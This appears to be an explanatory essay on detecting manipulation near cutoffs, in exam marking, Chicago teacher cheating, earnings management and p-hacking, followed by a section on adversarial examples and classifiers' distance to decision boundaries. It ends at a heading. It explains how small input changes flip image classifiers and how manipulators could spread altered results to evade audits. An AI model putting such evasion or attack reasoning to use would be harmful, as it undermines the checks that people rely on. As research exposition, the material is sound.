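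Re-marking individual scripts is a poor way to detect lifted marks. If each marker's error has a standard deviation of 3 points, the gap between two honest marks for the same script has a standard deviation of √(3² + 3²), or about 4.2 points, so a gap of 2.9 is ordinary. Suppose the auditor queries a script when the second mark is more than 7 points below the first, as happens with 5% of honest scripts. This rule catches only 18% of lifted scripts. Even if the board paid for a second marking of all 10,000 scripts, the auditor would query about 95 lifted scripts and 470 honest ones, so five out of six queries would be unfounded.

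The manipulation is far easier to detect in the number of scripts at exactly 65, the pass mark, which rises from about 305 to 835. Chance would typically move this number by about 17, so the excess is roughly 30 standard errors. In practice the auditor has to estimate the 305 from a fitted curve, but a curve that was 10% too low at that score would explain only 30 of the 530 extra scripts.

### Large shifts on the same exam

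Suppose the teachers leave the near-fails alone. Instead, a clerk adds 15 points to each of 530 scripts, chosen at random from those with 85 or less so that no score goes above 100.

| What the auditor checks | After 530 nudges | After 530 large shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | up 0.15 (1.3 standard errors) | up 0.80 (6.6 standard errors) |
| Pass rate | up 5.3 percentage points | up 1.6 percentage points |
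| A second mark for one altered script | 18% chance of a query | 97% chance of a query |
| Scripts at exactly 65 | from 305 to 835 (about 30 standard errors) | from 305 to 292 (less than 1 standard error) |

The clerk hands out about 7,950 points, five times as many as the teachers, and produces less than a third as many extra passes.

A difference of 6.6 standard errors makes the mean look like a more reliable check than it is, because the standard error accounts only for chance variation in which candidates sit the exam. The difficulty of the exam and the ability of the intake also vary from year to year, and either could easily move the mean by 0.8. The auditor can detect the spike at 65 without data from another year, by comparing it with neighbouring scores on the same exam.

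The distribution audit misses the clerk's changes because the altered scores are scattered, and the size of the changes has little to do with it. If the clerk had raised 530 candidates from 50 or below to exactly 65, the spike would have been as tall as the teachers'. Altered scores are easier to detect in a distribution audit when many of them land in the same place. How far each score moved matters in a case audit. Distribution audits detect nudges more easily than large shifts only because manipulators who want a pass, and have reason to avoid adding extra points, tend to stop at the same score.

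### Small groups and targeted re-marking

A spike at 65 is harder to detect in a small school. Among 50 candidates, one or two would honestly score 65, and lifting 40% of those on 60 to 64 would raise the number on 65 to about four. But an honest school has four or more candidates on 65 about 7% of the time. If the auditor flags only schools with five or more, false alarms drop to about 2%, but the auditor misses 59% of the schools that lift scores at this rate. With 500 candidates, the expected excess is nearly seven standard errors, so the auditor would rarely miss it.

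A low rate of manipulation has a similar effect. If the teachers of the 10,000 candidates lifted 4% of the near-fails instead of 40%, they would add 53 scripts at 65. This excess is still three standard errors, but a curve 10% too low would account for more than half of it.

An auditor limited to 200 re-marks can do much better by choosing which scripts to re-mark rather than sampling at random. A random sample of 200 would include about 11 lifted scripts. The second marks would average 0.15 lower than the first, with a standard error of 0.30, so the sample would not reveal the lifting. The auditor would need about 3,000 random re-marks for the gap to reach two standard errors.

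If all 200 scripts come from those recorded at exactly 65, about 127 of them have been lifted. The second marks are then about 1.8 points lower on average, or six standard errors. Marks for below-average scripts tend to rise slightly on a second marking, which would reduce the gap to about 1.4 points, still more than four standard errors. This shows that something is wrong at 65 but not which scripts are affected, because each individual gap is as noisy as before.

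The second markers might simply be stricter, as New York's re-markers may have been in 2005. The auditor can check by having the same people re-mark a batch of scripts that scored 70 to 75, where the gap should disappear if marks were inflated only near the cutoff. A smaller gap would also appear at 65 if the school had honestly re-marked only its near-fails, because some of them would have passed on a lucky second mark.

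Re-marking a script and checking the average score can both miss small nudges, but counting the scores around the cutoff reveals them if there are a few hundred cases and the manipulation is fairly common. Re-marking catches large shifts, but only if the auditor chooses the right cases.

### Altered answer sheets in Chicago

Teachers in Chicago sometimes filled in or corrected pupils' answers on multiple-choice tests, and the difficulty was identifying where this had happened. In *Rotten Apples*, Jacob and Levitt estimated that serious cheating by teachers or administrators occurred in at least 4–5% of the city's elementary classrooms each year. Their method looks for unusual patterns of answers within a class, without reference to any cutoff.

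They start by predicting how likely each pupil is to choose each answer, given the pupil's earlier scores and background. They then look for four signs that the answers did not come from the pupils:

- a block of identical answers that many pupils share on consecutive questions;
- answers that agree unusually closely across the whole class;
- close agreement on a few questions only;
- pupils who get hard questions right and easy ones wrong.

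A teacher in a hurry fills in the same run of answers on every sheet. A more careful teacher changes answers to scattered questions, and a very careful one changes a few different answers for each pupil.

Jacob and Levitt rank every class on each sign, square the ranks and add them up. Squaring gives extra weight to extreme results. If there were 1,000 classes and two signs, a class ranked 1,000th on one sign and 500th on the other would score 1,250,000, compared with 1,125,000 for a class ranked 750th on both.

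In spring 2002, the head of Chicago's schools let Jacob and Levitt test the method (*Catching Cheating Teachers*, 2002). In the trial, 117 classes took a different version of the test three to four weeks after the original. Specially trained staff ran the retest and guarded the answer sheets closely. A typical pupil gains about 15 points a year on this test's scale.

| Classes | Number of classes | Reading gain over the previous year | Change on reading retest | Change on maths retest |
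|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious answers and large gains | 51 | 28.8 | −16.2 | −10.7 |
| Suspicious answers, ordinary gains | 21 | 16.6 | −8.8 | −10.5 |
| Anonymous accusations | 4 | 26.2 | −6.8 | not retested |
| Large gains, no suspicious answers | 17 | 20.6 | +0.5 | −3.3 |
| Chosen at random | 24 | 14.5 | −2.3 | −2.3 |

(The figures for the random classes combine reading and maths.)

The most suspicious classes lost more than a year's worth of reading progress within a month, while the 17 classes with large gains and ordinary answers kept their reading gains. This comparison makes the result convincing because two innocent explanations should have lowered scores in both groups. Staff told the pupils that the retest would not affect them, so the pupils may have tried less hard, and a class that has done unusually well once will often do less well the next time. The economists chose these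 classes before the retest, so they could not have fitted the categories to the outcome.

The maths results are less clear. Even after the retest, the most suspicious classes had gained 19.3 points over the year, more than the city average of 16.9. Jacob and Levitt think some of these classes had made real progress, because the screening partly selected classes for their large gains. It had to rely on gains because the following year's scores, which the original method also used, did not yet exist.

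The retest also showed which signs best predicted a fall in scores. Classes in the top 1% for getting hard questions right and easy ones wrong lost about 10 points more than others, roughly as much as the three other signs predicted together. Identical blocks of answers predicted a fall of only 3 to 4 points. The city then investigated 29 classes where scores had fallen by more than a year's progress on average. Jacob and Levitt knew of only one case in the previous decade in which the city had disciplined anyone for cheating on this test.

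This evidence concerns large shifts. Reading scores fell by more than 7 points in over 80% of the most suspicious classes, but in none of the classes with large gains and ordinary answers. If a teacher had added 2 points to the class average, that class would have been impossible to tell apart from the randomly chosen classes, whose scores fell by 2.3 points. Jacob and Levitt acknowledge that some classes in their comparison group may have cheated in ways their method does not detect.

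Chicago had almost 7,000 classes and money to retest at most 120, so it used patterns in the results to choose which classes to retest, just as the auditor used a pattern to choose where to make 200 re-marks at 65. In Chicago, though, the retests were strong enough evidence to support an accusation against a particular class, because the shifts were so large.

### Profits just above zero

Company accounts offer many more possible nudges. A company that makes a small loss can often report a small profit instead by slightly lowering its estimate of bad debts or delaying some spending until after the year ends. *Earnings management* means choosing accounting methods or business decisions to reach a desired profit figure. Burgstahler and Dichev (1997), in *Earnings management to avoid earnings decreases and losses*, found unusually few small losses and unusually many small profits among US companies.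 They also found unusually few small decreases in profit from the previous year and unusually many small increases.

Researchers usually divide each company's profit by its market value at the start of the year to compare large and small companies. They count the companies in each bar of a histogram, with bars often 0.005 wide. For a company worth $1 billion, the bar just below zero covers losses of up to $5 million. *The disappearance of the zero-earnings discontinuity* (Chardonnens, Fiechter and Wallmeier, 2022) reports that before 1995 this bar held only about half as many companies as a smooth curve would predict.

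Burgstahler and Chuk (2015), in *Do scaling and selection explain earnings discontinuities?*, explain the pattern as Diamond and Persson explain the teacher's choice, except that the reward is better terms from lenders and suppliers instead of a pass. Large companies can close larger dollar gaps, partly because auditors tolerate larger discrepancies in their accounts.

Durtschi and Easton (2005), in *Earnings Management?*, argued that the shape of the distribution alone does not prove earnings management. One of their alternative explanations is that researchers divide earnings by market value. Suppose one company earns $1 million and another loses $1 million. If investors value the profitable company at $250 million and the other at $100 million, the scaled results are 0.004 and −0.01. The profit falls into the bar next to zero and the loss falls outside it, although neither company manipulated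 anything. Durtschi and Easton also argued that researchers' samples may leave out more companies on one side of zero than on the other, and they showed that the jump at zero disappears when profits are not scaled.

Burgstahler and Chuk reply that the test made the jump disappear. Durtschi and Easton left profits unscaled and used bars of the same dollar width for every company, but the typical company in the largest quarter of companies was worth about $2 billion and the typical one in the smallest quarter about $7.5 million. A width that suits one group is far too wide or too narrow for the other, and bars that are too wide can hide a jump. When Burgstahler and Chuk left profits unscaled but used wider bars for larger companies, they found significant jumps in the three larger quarters and no clear result in the smallest.

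This reply answers the scaling objection well, because the jump appears in unscaled data. Burgstahler and Chuk also cite research showing no jumps in closely related profit measures that companies have little reason to manage, although the same distortions should affect those measures too. But a jump at zero doesn't show that anyone falsified accounts. They acknowledge that it also includes companies that reached zero through real decisions, such as selling an asset or cutting costs, and some of those decisions may have been sensible. They cite a survey in which 99.4% of finance chiefs believed that at least some companies manage earnings, but nearly everyone would probably agree with such a weak statement.

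### When a small misstatement is material

Financial auditors look for *material* misstatements, meaning those a reasonable investor would probably consider important. A common rule of thumb treats a misstatement of less than 5% as immaterial, which gives managers a margin they can exploit. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) said that some companies were increasingly using "immaterial" adjustments to manage their reported profits.

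The SEC's *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999) discusses a company that has overstated its net income by 4%, whose managers and auditor conclude that the error doesn't matter because no item is off by more than 5%. The SEC's staff accept the 5% rule as a starting point, but warn companies and auditors that relying on it alone has no basis in law or in the accounting literature.

According to the bulletin, a small misstatement may be material if it turns a loss into a profit, hides a failure to meet analysts' forecasts, keeps a company within the terms of a loan or secures a bonus for its managers. For example, a company with sales of $1 billion that reports a profit of $1 million instead of a loss of $1 million has misstated its result by only 0.2% of sales. Each of these cases involves a cutoff, and the auditor has to ask what decision the error changed as well as how big it was.

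The staff also reject the idea that a deliberate misstatement is harmless if it is small. Managers who misstate a figure to manage earnings presumably think investors will care about the result, and the staff treat this as possible evidence of materiality. They add that investors would probably want to know if managers routinely misstated profits by just under the percentage limit. The auditor's tolerance is itself a cutoff, and managers can keep their misstatements below it.

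An exam board could apply the same principle by treating a one-point discrepancy as serious when it separates a pass from a fail, and as trivial when it separates an 80 from an 81. This would stop auditors from dismissing small errors that matter, but would not help them tell an error from honest disagreement. That is sometimes easier in accounting, where an auditor can settle some items exactly by checking an invoice or a bank statement. The bulletin lists the precision of an item among the things an auditor should consider. An error in a figure the company could have measured exactly is harder to excuse than the same error in an estimate.

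The bulletin gives the SEC staff's views and is not a formal Commission rule. In it, the staff ask auditors to consider misstatements together as well as individually, because several small errors in the same direction can add up to a material one.

### Adapting to an audit of patterns

In the invented exam, teachers who expected a distribution audit could spread the 530 candidates whose scores they raised evenly from 65 to 69. Each of these scores would then have about 106 scripts too many, an excess of six standard errors, instead of 30 standard errors at a single score. But the gap below the cutoff would not change. Of the 1,326 candidates expected from 60 to 64, 530 would still be missing, a shortage of more than 15 standard errors. Spreading the scores would therefore weaken the evidence mainly for an auditor who looked only for a spike and not for the gap.

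To hide the gap too, the teachers would have to raise the lower scores as well. They could get the same pass rate and keep the curve smooth by adding an average of 1.8 points to every script, but this would take about 18,400 points instead of 1,530. The mean would then rise by about 15 standard errors, so the teachers would avoid detection only if the board had no reliable estimate of what the mean should have been.

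Manipulators can also be selective about when they misreport, as a study of air pollution in China shows. Cities reported their own daily pollution figures, and a day counted as a "blue-sky day" if its pollution index was no higher than 100. In *Effortless Perfection*, Ghanem and Zhang (2014) examined the reports from 2001 to 2010 and found a suspicious jump at the cutoff in about half of the cities. The suspicious reports tended to come on days when misreporting was hardest to detect.

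Cities can also reach the cutoff honestly, for example by restricting traffic or closing factories when they expect a bad day, which would produce some bunching without any false reports. But there is less reason for honest measures to be concentrated on the days when a false report is least likely to be noticed. If the cities were misreporting, they seem to have been avoiding checks on individual days, as people who fear a case audit would. This did not protect them from a distribution audit, because the jump at the cutoff remained.

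#### The fading jump in US profits

Gilliam, Heflin and Paterson (2015), in *Evidence that the zero-earnings discontinuity has disappeared*, found that the jump at zero in the distribution of US company profits vanished soon after Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002. The Act followed accounting scandals and tightened the rules on audits and internal controls, so the change looks at first like a response to scrutiny.

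Chardonnens and colleagues point out that the technology boom distorted the count. Many companies with almost no sales went public in the late 1990s. They made losses, but investors valued them so highly that the losses were tiny relative to their market value. A company that lost $4 million and was worth $1 billion would have a scaled result of −0.004, in the bar just below zero. These companies filled the gap that others had left there, so the jump would have shrunk even if nobody had stopped managing earnings.

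After removing companies with sales below $2 million, Chardonnens and colleagues found a slower, less steady decline. The bar just below zero held 68% fewer companies than expected in 1991, 39% fewer in 1997 and 41% fewer in 2002. The shortage was only 5% in 2006 but returned to 41% in 2010. They suggest that changes to the New York Stock Exchange's listing rules may have contributed. Before 1995, a company needed profits to be sure of keeping its listing. Later, a large enough company could keep its listing despite losses, so it had less reason to turn a small loss into a small profit.

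Their case against a sudden effect of the Act depends partly on the width of the bars. With bars three times as wide, the shortage below zero falls abruptly, from 23% in 2002 to nothing in 2003. The unusually high figure for 2002 exaggerates this drop, since the shortage was only 11% to 15% in the previous three years.

The SEC's guidance may also have helped. Kerstein and Rai (2018), in *Reexamination of earnings management before and after SOX*, found that the jump in quarterly profits fell significantly in 2000, after the SEC's staff had issued Bulletin 99 and the related Bulletin 100. They found only mixed evidence of a further effect from the Act. The annual figures of Chardonnens and colleagues also show a shortage of only 7% in 2000, but it was back to 32% a year later, so any effect of the guidance on the nudging of annual profits did not last long.

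Quarterly results are a useful comparison because US companies do not have to have them audited. *Prevalence of the Zero-Earnings Discontinuity in Quarterly Reported Earnings* (2025) reports that the jump in quarterly profits persisted after the Act and shrank less than the jump in annual profits. This fits the idea that auditors reduced the jump in annual profits. It is also some evidence against the change in listing rules being the whole explanation, although those rules concerned annual results more than quarterly ones.

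Companies may also have switched methods. Enomoto and Yamaguchi (2017), in *Discontinuities in earnings and earnings change distributions after J-SOX implementation*, cite evidence that after the Act US companies managed profits less through accounting entries and more through real business decisions. An accountant can adjust an entry after the year has ended, when the company knows exactly how far it is from zero, whereas a manager who cuts spending in November has to guess. Profits managed through real decisions would therefore land less precisely and form a lower, wider hump, much like the one formed when teachers spread their lifted scores from 65 to 69. Part of the apparent improvement could come from this loss of precision.

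A smaller jump at zero could reflect more honest accounts, a weaker incentive to manipulate or less precise manipulation, and the histogram alone cannot show which. Investors' loss of interest in whether a result is just above or below zero would be enough to cause some of the decline. None of this research shows that companies deliberately flattened the distribution because researchers were studying it.

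#### Scientific results that leave no jump

Scientists also face a cutoff, because many journals treat a finding as significant if its *p-value* is below 5%. The p-value is the chance of getting a result at least that strong if there were no real effect. Researchers who try several analyses and report whichever looks best are *p-hacking*. Readers can look for p-hacking by checking the shape of the distribution of p-values from many studies.

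Elliott, Kudrin and Wüthrich (2022) compare two ways of p-hacking in *The Power of Tests for Detecting p-Hacking*. In the first, a researcher tries another analysis only if the p-value isn't below 5%. In the second, the researcher runs every analysis and reports the smallest p-value. They find that tests often have little power to detect either method, and that the second is much harder to detect.

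Suppose 1,000 researchers each study something that has no effect, and each can run two independent analyses. If they all report the first, p-values are spread evenly and about 50 researchers get a significant result by chance. If they run the second analysis only when the first p-value is above 0.05, and then report the smaller of the two, about 98 do. The number is the same if they always run both and report the smaller.

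Both practices therefore nearly double the number of false findings, but they cause little or no drop in the frequency of p-values at the cutoff. Under the stopping rule, p-values just below 5% are 1.95 times as common as they would be with honest reporting, and those just above are 1.90 times as common. This is a drop of less than 3%, but it would be about 21% with ten analyses instead of two. If researchers always report the smallest p-value, there is no drop.

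The teachers in New York left far more obvious evidence of manipulation than the researchers did, because they could control the score. A teacher can add exactly the 2 points a student needs, but a researcher who needs a lower p-value has to run another analysis, which may give 4.9% or 0.3%. Researchers who reuse most of the same data have even less control, because their p-values barely change from one analysis to the next.

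In the calculation, an auditor who knew that the effects were zero would notice the excess of small p-values at once. Real auditors do not know this, and a field with many real effects would also produce an excess of small p-values. Auditors therefore test for patterns that honest research could not produce. *Detecting p-hacking* (Elliott, Kudrin and Wüthrich, 2019) shows that, under general conditions, p-values from honest research do not become more common as they get larger, so a hump just below 5% is suspicious. For a common type of statistical test, the paper also derives limits on how many small p-values honest research can produce. Only the tests based on those limits have any power to detect researchers who report the smallest p-value.

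Faridani (2025), in *When is p-hacking detectable?*, proves that some p-hacking is undetectable from the reported results alone, however many there are. The proof uses *t-statistics*, which measure an estimated effect in standard errors. An honest t-statistic is the true effect plus random noise. Suppose the true effects in a field follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and every researcher runs two tests and reports the larger t-statistic. The reported results are then distributed as

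Z₁ + max(Z₂, Z₃)

where Z₁ is the true effect and the other two terms are the noise in the two tests, all with the same bell curve. But the sum would look the same if Z₁ were the noise in a single honest test and max(Z₂, Z₃) were the true effect. A p-hacked field whose true effects average zero is therefore indistinguishable from an honest one with larger effects, averaging about 0.56 if the two tests are independent.

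This disguise works only if the true effects vary enough. For two independent tests, it works if the effects include a bell-shaped component with at least half the variance of the noise. The stopping rule always leaves a jump at the cutoff, though detecting it may take a very large collection of studies. Faridani also shows that rare p-hacking is hard to detect whatever its form. If the share of p-hackers is on the order of one over the square root of the number of results, which would be 1% for 10,000 results, no valid test detects p-hacking more often than it raises false alarms.

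A researcher who expects readers to look for a jump at 5% can therefore avoid leaving one, without losing any significant results, by running every analysis and reporting the best. Elliott et al. and Faridani show that this would work, but they don't show that researchers do it to avoid detection, and many may do it without thinking about detection.

The tests can also give a positive result when no researcher has p-hacked. If journals reject insignificant results, the number of published p-values will drop sharply above 5% even if every researcher reported honestly. Elliott and colleagues therefore treat a positive result as evidence of p-hacking, selective publication or both. Rounding is also a problem because printed results cluster at round values, and different corrections for this have led to different conclusions from the same data.

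Faridani designed a test that measures how far the distribution of reported results is from the nearest one that honest research could have produced, allowing for the largest error rounding could cause. The test detected distortions in all four types of study examined, using 19,155 results from 641 articles in leading economics journals. Seven older tests detected none in the same results after a common correction for rounding.

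Neither the new test nor the older ones found evidence of p-hacking in 17,680 results from 5,310 large medical trials. To check whether the tests could have detected it, Faridani repeatedly drew 1,500 of these trials and simulated p-hacking by switching the reported outcome in some of them to a more favourable one. Only the new test had much chance of detecting the switches, so the older tests' results are weak evidence that the researchers reported honestly. The new test's result is stronger evidence, but it can't rule out kinds of p-hacking that leave a distribution that looks like honest reporting.

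## Adversarial examples and the distance to a classifier's boundary

An image classifier is a program that assigns each picture to a category, such as "whale" or "turtle". To make an adversarial example, an attacker changes a picture, usually too slightly for a person to notice, and the classifier itself then computes a score for the altered picture.

A classifier's *decision boundary* is the set of inputs where two categories tie for first place. It corresponds to the cutoff on an exam. An exam candidate has one total and therefore one distance to the cutoff, but a picture consists of thousands of numbers, one for each colour at each point, so its distance to the boundary depends on which numbers change and in which direction. A picture's margin is the shortest of these distances.

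### The shortest distance to a boundary

This distance is easiest to work out for a linear classifier, which multiplies each feature of the input by a weight and adds up the results:

f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

The classifier outputs "whale" if f(x) is positive and "turtle" if it is negative, so the boundary is where f(x) is zero. An exam is a classifier of this kind, in which the features are the marks on each question, every weight is 1, and b is minus the pass mark.

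Suppose someone changes the features by r₁, r₂ and so on. The score then changes by w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …. The length of the change, written |r|, is the square root of the sum of the squares. Among all changes of the same length, the one that moves the score most alters each feature in proportion to its weight, and it moves the score by |w| × |r|. Reaching the boundary means moving the score by |f(x)|, so the shortest change that gets there has length

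distance = |f(x)| / |w|

For example, suppose two features have weights 3 and 4, b is −10, and the input is (4, 2). The score is 12 + 8 − 10 = 10 and the length of w is √(9 + 16) = 5, so the distance to the boundary is 10/5 = 2. The shortest change that reaches the boundary subtracts 1.2 from the first feature and 1.6 from the second, which gives (2.8, 0.4) and a score of exactly zero. A slightly longer change in the same direction changes the classification.

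### Many features, small changes

Suppose that all the weights are the same size, |w| is 1, and a case has a margin of 1. With 100 features, each weight is 0.1 and the shortest change moves each feature by 0.1. Each move shifts the score by 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.01, and the 100 moves add up to 1. With 10,000 features, each weight is 0.01 and each feature has to move by only 0.01. Each move then shifts the score by 0.0001, and the 10,000 moves again add up to 1.

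If brightness runs from 0 to 1, people might well notice a change of 0.1 at every point of a picture, but they would hardly notice a change of 0.01. The direction of the change also matters. If each of the 10,000 features moved up or down by 0.01 at random, most of the effects would cancel out and the score would typically change by 0.01, a hundredth of what the attacker needs. A picture can therefore withstand a lot of random noise and still be very close to the boundary in one direction.

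A margin of 1 isn't unusually small here. If the features vary independently and evenly between 0 and 1, the score has a standard deviation of only about 0.29, however many features there are. If the boundary also runs through the middle of the cases, nearly all of them score within 1 of it, even though with 10,000 features the highest and lowest possible scores are 100 apart.

On an exam with 100 one-mark questions and a pass mark of 65, |w| is 10, so a candidate on 40 is 25/10, or 2.5, from the boundary. The shortest change that reaches it adds a quarter of a mark to every answer. Exam totals spread out because a student who does well on one question tends to do well on the others, so the differences add up. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph also tend to vary together, so real pictures may be further from the boundary than this calculation suggests, and researchers had to measure the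 distance.

### Measuring the distance in neural networks

A neural network's boundary is curved, and no simple formula gives the distance to it. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) estimates the distance by applying the linear formula repeatedly. The method replaces the curved boundary with a flat approximation, moves to the nearest point on it, and repeats from there until the label changes. With more than two categories, it uses whichever boundary is nearest. It usually needed fewer than three rounds.

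They divided each distance by the length of the image's pixel vector and averaged the results for two networks on each of three image datasets.

| Images | Numbers per image | Average distance to the boundary, relative to the image |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 784 | 11% and 20% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 3,072 | 2.3% and 3.0% |
| Larger photographs (ImageNet) | about 150,000 | 0.19% and 0.27% |

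In the linear example, the relative distance shrinks with the square root of the number of features, so it should be about 14 times smaller for the ImageNet photographs than for the digits. The measured distances were 40 to 100 times smaller. The number of features is probably not the only reason, because ImageNet also has a thousand categories instead of ten, and each extra category adds boundaries that might be nearby.

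These figures are upper estimates of the distance to the boundary. An adversarial example shows that the boundary is no further away than the example, as *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* (2026) points out, but a closer example may exist. A poor search therefore makes a classifier look safer than it is. An earlier, cruder method gave distances about five times higher on average, and more than ten times higher on ImageNet.

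*The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) looked beyond the single nearest point on the boundary and measured the distance from each test image along a series of directions. The distance grew from one direction to the next, but most of the growth came in the first few. It varied less in networks given *adversarial training*, in which developers train a network on altered images with their correct labels. An attacker needs only one direction in which the boundary is close, but there therefore seem to be several in which it is fairly close.

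### Why ordinary pictures lie so close

Researchers still disagree about what causes adversarial examples. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) acknowledge this in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, where they review the main theories.

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed the oldest of these theories in 2015. It holds that neural networks behave almost linearly over short distances, so many tiny changes add up, as in the calculation with 10,000 features. DeepFool needed only a few rounds, which fits this theory, since a perfectly linear classifier would need one. But Salvatore and colleagues note that attacks with several steps work better than single-step attacks. The extra steps would gain nothing if networks were really linear. Linearity also doesn't explain why the margins are so small. One later theory holds that the boundary is tilted, so that it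 passes close to the data in directions in which real pictures hardly vary.

#### The geometry of many dimensions

Other researchers attribute adversarial examples to the geometry of high-dimensional space. On a sphere in thousands of dimensions, nearly all of the surface lies close to any given equator, so a region that covers little of the sphere can still be close to almost every point on it. If the classifier mislabels the inputs in such a region, nearly every input is close to a mislabeled one.

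*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) summarises several theorems that build on this fact. For data spread over concentric spheres, adversarial examples exist even for the best possible classifier. They also exist for data spread thinly enough over a high-dimensional cube, even if the classifier never makes a mistake on ordinary inputs. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) applies related geometry to networks with random weights, and its result suggests that adversarial examples can arise without training.

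Most combinations of pixel values look like static, however, and real photographs, such as pictures of dogs, occupy a tiny part of the space of possible images. Another theorem in the same summary shows that adversarial examples are not inevitable when each category's data are concentrated enough. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a survey of deep learning theory, treats the sphere results as a warning about geometry and concludes that they probably don't explain practical adversarial examples by themselves. Human vision supports this view, since the alterations that fool networks generally don't fool people.

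Salvatore and colleagues also use geometry, but they study the set of pictures that a network confidently assigns to a category. For an ordinary network trained on the small CIFAR-10 photographs, this set extends in about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions, whereas real photographs of one category vary in only 10 to 20. Most of what the network confidently labels "cat" looks like noise to a person. Since the "cat" set nearly fills the space, any picture of a dog must be close to it.

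They tested this idea on 18 networks that differed in how well they withstood attack. The more robust networks had sets with fewer dimensions, and random pictures were further from those sets, though even the most robust networks' sets still had about 250 dimensions. This is a correlation, and adversarial training might reduce the number of dimensions as a side effect of whatever makes a network robust. Their simplified mathematical model explains only part of the closeness. As the set grows to fill the space, the root-mean-square distance from a random picture falls from about 22 to about 7. That is still well above the total change of at most 1.7 allowed in the usual test on these photographs, where each number can change by up to 8/255. In the actual networks, the measured distances fell much further, towards zero.

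#### Ordinary mistakes under noise

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, start from a less mysterious weakness. Classifiers make some mistakes when random noise is added to a picture. For a linear classifier, the rate of these mistakes determines the distance to the boundary:

distance = −σ × Φ⁻¹(μ)

Here σ (sigma) is the standard deviation of the noise in each number, μ (mu) is the share of noisy copies the classifier gets wrong, and Φ⁻¹ converts that share into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. For an error rate of 1%, Φ⁻¹ is about −2.33, so a σ of 0.1 implies a mistake at a distance of 0.23.

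A typical noisy copy is σ × √n away from the original, where n is the number of features. For a CIFAR-10 photograph, that distance is 5.54, which is 24 times the distance to the nearest mistake, even though only one noisy copy in a hundred is a mistake. With three features, a typical copy would be 0.17 away, closer than the nearest mistake.

| Share of noisy copies misclassified | Distance to the nearest mistake | Typical noisy copy is further away by a factor of |
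|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.13 | 43 |
| 1% | 0.23 | 24 |
| 0.1% | 0.31 | 18 |
| 1 in a million | 0.48 | 12 |

Cutting the error rate under noise from 1% to one in a million only about doubles the distance from a picture to the boundary. A developer who wants to move the boundary well away from the picture must therefore eliminate almost all errors under noise.

Neural networks aren't linear, so Ford and colleagues checked the formula on several networks, using the level of noise at which each picture was misclassified 1% of the time. For most pictures, the distance to the boundary was close to the linear prediction. The adversarially trained network deviated most, with boundaries further away than predicted. Individual pictures could differ a good deal. For one photograph of a panda, 0.1% of the noisy copies were classified as "miniature poodle". The formula predicted that the nearest such mistake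 would be at a distance of 0.246, and a search found one at 0.189. But a search for any wrong label found one at 0.024, about a tenth of the distance predicted for the poodle.

A theorem about Gaussian noise strengthens the argument by showing that, among all sets of mistakes with the same probability, the one furthest from the typical noisy picture has a flat boundary. If a classifier gets 1% of noisy copies wrong, at least half of the copies must therefore lie within 2.33σ of a mistake, however the classifier is designed. The theorem applies only to the noisy copies, and the evidence for the clean picture comes from the measurements.

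This account has the best support of the three because its numerical prediction roughly held for several real networks. It does not explain why classifiers make mistakes under noise that a person would not. A 2019 theory from Ilyas and colleagues may partly explain this. They proposed that networks rely on patterns that people cannot see but that do help predict the category, and that an attacker can alter these patterns without changing anything a person would notice.

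### Whether low-margin inputs are easier to flip

On an exam, the candidate with the smaller margin is always easier to lift over the pass mark. The equivalent margin for a classifier is the distance to the boundary, meaning the size of the smallest change that flips the result. Operators can read only the score, usually the top category's lead over the runner-up, and a larger lead can go with a shorter distance. For example, if one picture's top category leads by 10 points and a change of length 1 can move the lead by up to 100, the picture is roughly 0.1 from the boundary. If another picture's top category leads by only 2 points but a change of length 1 can move the lead by at most 5, that picture is about 0.4 away, four times as far as the first despite its smaller lead.

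Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, tested how often this happens. Using networks that had undergone various kinds of adversarial training, they estimated the distance to the boundary for 10,000 test pictures and compared it with the lead. In most of the networks the two agreed well, with a rank correlation of up to 0.86. At that level, the picture with the smaller lead in a random pair is also closer to the boundary about 93% of the time. In two networks, however, the lead was a poor guide to which pictures an attacker could flip.

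They also proved that the lead can separate the vulnerable pictures from the others at every cutoff distance only if it ranks all pictures in the same order as the distance does. For networks that fail this condition, they trained a substitute score on the networks' internal features, and this score followed the distance more closely than the lead did.

These results come from networks that resist at least some attacks. In an ordinary network, nearly every picture is so close to the boundary that an operator can learn little from its margin about whether an attacker could change its classification. In exam terms, the manipulable range covers almost everyone. Adversarial training narrows that range but still leaves more than a few borderline cases. Among the CIFAR-10 networks whose pictures Salvatore and colleagues displayed, the most robust classified 71% of test pictures correctly under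 attack, and a stronger attack might lower that figure.

An input very close to the boundary can change class without an attacker. Graphics processors add up long lists of numbers in an order that can vary from run to run, and the rounding errors vary with it. *Robustness of deep learning classification to adversarial input on GPUs* (2025) shows that this can be a source of vulnerability near the boundary. There is also some evidence from language models that a small margin means a fragile answer. A language model selects each word from many candidates, so these selections have boundaries too. *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* (2026) found that a model's internal features lay closer to these boundaries when its answer was made up.

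#### Two different boundaries

Unlike an exam score near the pass mark, a picture can be borderline for a classifier and perfectly clear to a person, because the classifier's boundary is not where a person would draw it. In *When adversarial examples are excusable*, Kindermans and Staats (2022) studied an artificial task in which they knew the true boundary. With nearly unlimited training data, the classifier's ordinary mistakes lay close to the true boundary, in cases that people also found harder, but adversarial examples turned up almost everywhere and were often obvious mistakes.

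Kindermans and Staats then allowed only alterations that produced images the task could really contain. Adversarial errors fell by 90%, and those that remained were mostly close to the true boundary. The remaining errors resembled borderline exam scripts, where a small change in the work might justify a different result, but the 90% that disappeared have no real counterpart in exam marking.

### Detecting altered pictures by their distance

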